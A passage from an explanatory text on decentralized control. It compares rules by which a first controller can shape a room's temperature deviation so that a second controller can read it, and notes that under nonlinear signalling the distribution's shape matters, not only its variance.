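| Remove 4% of the deviation | 2.9 |
| Remove 96% of the deviation | 0.1 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 5.0 |
| Move to the nearest multiple of 6.5 | 0.6 |

The team therefore has to choose the first unit's rule before deciding what the second unit should keep of its reading. If the levels are +5 and −5, the second unit can keep only the sign of the reading and lose almost nothing. If they are multiples of 6.5, it can't tell from the sign whether the room is at 6.5 or 13 degrees. Once the team has fixed the first rule, the expected value of x₁ given the reading is enough for the second unit to act on.

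The team needs much more information to choose the rules themselves. Zhu and Başar point out that the variance is a sufficient summary of earlier decisions when signalling is linear, but that the shape of the distribution also matters when signalling is nonlinear. For example, x₁ has a variance of 25 if the first unit does nothing, and also if it moves the room to +5 or −5. But the second unit's expected squared error is 0.96 in the first case and 0.00002 in the second.
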